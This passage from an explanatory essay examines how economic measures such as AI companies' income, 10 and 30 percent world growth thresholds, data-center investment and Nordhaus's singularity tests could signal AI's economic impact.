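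A milestone based on AI's income would have to specify whether these suppliers' income counts. Leaving it out ignores the companies that own most of the machines AI runs on. Including the income of everyone who supplies the computing brings the total back to roughly what customers paid, but counts part of the income of power stations and memory factories as AI's. Some of that income would not depend on AI doing any work. According to EconoTimes, some of Anthropic's long-term contracts require it to pay for computing capacity it doesn't use.

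AI companies' income also leaves out AI that firms run for themselves. If a bank runs a free model on its own servers to detect fraud, nobody sells the AI's work, and the benefit shows up in the bank's profit. This could be a large omission. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### The 30 percent and 10 percent thresholds

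A growth milestone avoids the question of whose income counts, because it includes any increase in output, no matter who receives it. The best-known threshold comes from Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. That is about ten times the average of recent decades.

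Nadella proposed a lower threshold in his interview with Patel. He dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent. He reasoned that if AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, growth should be too. He also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for developed countries, so his threshold was less precise than the 10 percent figure suggests.

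| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times as high |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times as high |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times as high |

Both thresholds use world output, which makes them harder to cross without AI. A small country can grow this fast for other reasons. Guyana's economy, for example, grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 because of new offshore oil fields.

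AI could do a large share of human work without meeting either threshold. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all paid work in the United States by 2030, and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Spread evenly over five years, that adds about 6 percentage points to annual growth, bringing the total to about 8 percent if normal growth is 2 percent.

### How replacing workers could speed up growth

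The main argument for explosive growth is that AI would let investment increase the supply of labor, as it already does the supply of machines. Suppose labor receives 60 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between labor and machines is 1. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by only 32 percent (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), because the same number of people have to operate them. If AI and robots could do every job, investment could double the workforce too, and output would double as long as land and natural resources didn't run short.

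The growth rate would then depend on how much the economy invests and how productive its capital is:

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation rate

Suppose the economy invests 25 percent of its output, each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, and 5.5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.055, or a little under 3 percent, similar to US growth today. Unless technology improves, output per dollar of capital falls as machines pile up because the number of workers is limited. AI workers can remove that limit, so output per dollar doesn't have to fall and growth can continue through investment alone.

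Replacing workers is not enough to reach 30 percent growth. At the same rates of investment and depreciation, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $1.42 a year, more than four times as much as now. A $50,000 robot would need to produce $71,000 of output a year, or $100,000 if it lost a fifth of its value to wear every year. That seems possible for a robot that can replace a full-time worker, but houses and pipelines produce far less relative to their cost.

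Better technology could make capital that productive. Davidson's 2021 report describes a feedback loop that he thinks operated for most of history, in which more people produced more ideas, and better technology allowed the population to grow. The loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because greater output would pay for more AI systems that do research, and their discoveries would raise output again. This part of the argument holds only if the number of these systems grows at least as fast as ideas become harder to find.

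### Bottlenecks and slow investment

The bottleneck objection is that weak links, tasks that AI can't do, would limit growth. If such tasks make up 10 percent of output and people can't do any more of them, then with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output could never exceed ten times its starting level. But that limit would still allow almost nine years of growth at 30 percent a year, if the supply of machines increased quickly enough. Bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against decades of explosive growth than against a short burst.

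The need for investment could delay even a short burst of growth. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, expanding all of it by 30 percent would take 90 percent of a year's output. Replacing what wears out would take another sixth of a year's output, so the total is more than the economy produces in a year. Expanding the stock by 10 percent would still take almost half of a year's output, including replacement. An AI boom would therefore have to start in a small and very productive part of the economy, such as factories that build robots and chips.

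Such a boom could take years to show up in total growth. Suppose an AI-run sector produces 1 percent of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent. The whole economy grows by only 4 percent in the first year. Growth passes 10 percent in the fifth year and 30 percent in the seventh, although the AI may have been able to run the sector without people from the start.

Firms also have to reorganize before they can benefit from AI. Nadella told Patel that this kind of change would be "a real challenge". He compared AI to the arrival of personal computers, email and spreadsheets. Before those, a company like Microsoft prepared its forecasts using faxes and office memos. Each of these objections gives a reason for growth to lag behind what AI can do, though none shows that explosive growth is impossible.

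### Data centers that count before they do any work

GDP includes investment, so a data center adds to output while workers are building it. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, of which $6 billion is for imported chips. Imports don't count as US production, so US GDP rises by about $4 billion, even if the company never switches the chips on.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate in November. Axios reported that the upward revision reflected stronger consumer spending and business investment, fueled by the AI build-out. That growth is high for the United States, but it is only partly evidence of how much AI's own work added to output. The rate is also annualized from a single quarter, in which output rose by about 1.1 percent.

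Data center construction raises GDP growth only while spending on it is increasing. If companies spend $400 billion on US-built data centers one year and $600 billion the next, the extra $200 billion adds about 0.6 percent to GDP. If they spend $600 billion again in the third year, construction adds nothing to growth. If they then stop building because they have enough capacity, growth falls, perhaps just as the AI in those data centers takes over the most work.

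The boom may last for some time. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about half scheduled through 2030. But these are plans, so they reflect what Anthropic expects its AI to do rather than what it has done.

GDP growth can also fail to reflect AI that is already very capable. If a law required a doctor to read every X-ray, an AI that read them better than any doctor would add nothing to GDP. Even widely used AI may add very little if it is free. If a family plans a trip with a free chatbot instead of paying a travel agent $200, it gets the same service, but GDP falls by $200 unless the family spends the money on something else.

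### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Several economic trends together could give an earlier and more reliable sign than growth alone. In his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether computing and AI were about to make growth accelerate without limit. He considered two ways this could happen.

One way is through what people buy. Information goods, such as software, get cheaper much faster than haircuts or houses. If people then spend a larger share of their money on information goods, the fast-improving part of the economy carries more weight and raises total growth. If they spend a smaller share, slow-improving goods come to dominate, as in the Baumol effects that Davidson expects.

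The other is through how firms produce. If computers and other information capital can easily replace workers, firms keep adding them and growth speeds up. Nordhaus looked for several signs of this:

- Productivity growth is accelerating.
- Capital receives a rising share of income.
- The capital stock is growing faster than output.
- Computers, software and similar assets make up a rising share of all capital.
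- Wages are growing faster and faster, because each worker has more capital to work with.

Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising, but so slowly that Nordhaus thought a singularity was probably on the order of a century away.

Data from 2026 would strengthen some of the signs but not settle the question. The share of US income that doesn't go to labor has continued to rise and productivity growth has picked up, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to either. Spending on AI has risen sharply while prices have fallen. Anthropic's revenue was 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, despite its price cuts. But its models had also become much better, so the increase doesn't show how customers would respond to lower prices alone.

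Trends from before 2021 may also be a poor guide to the future. Nordhaus's tests depend on how easily computers replaced workers in the past, when most software could do only narrow tasks. AI that can do almost any job would be a much closer substitute for people. The old data would then make a singularity look further away than it was, and the tests would turn positive only after firms had started using the new AI widely.
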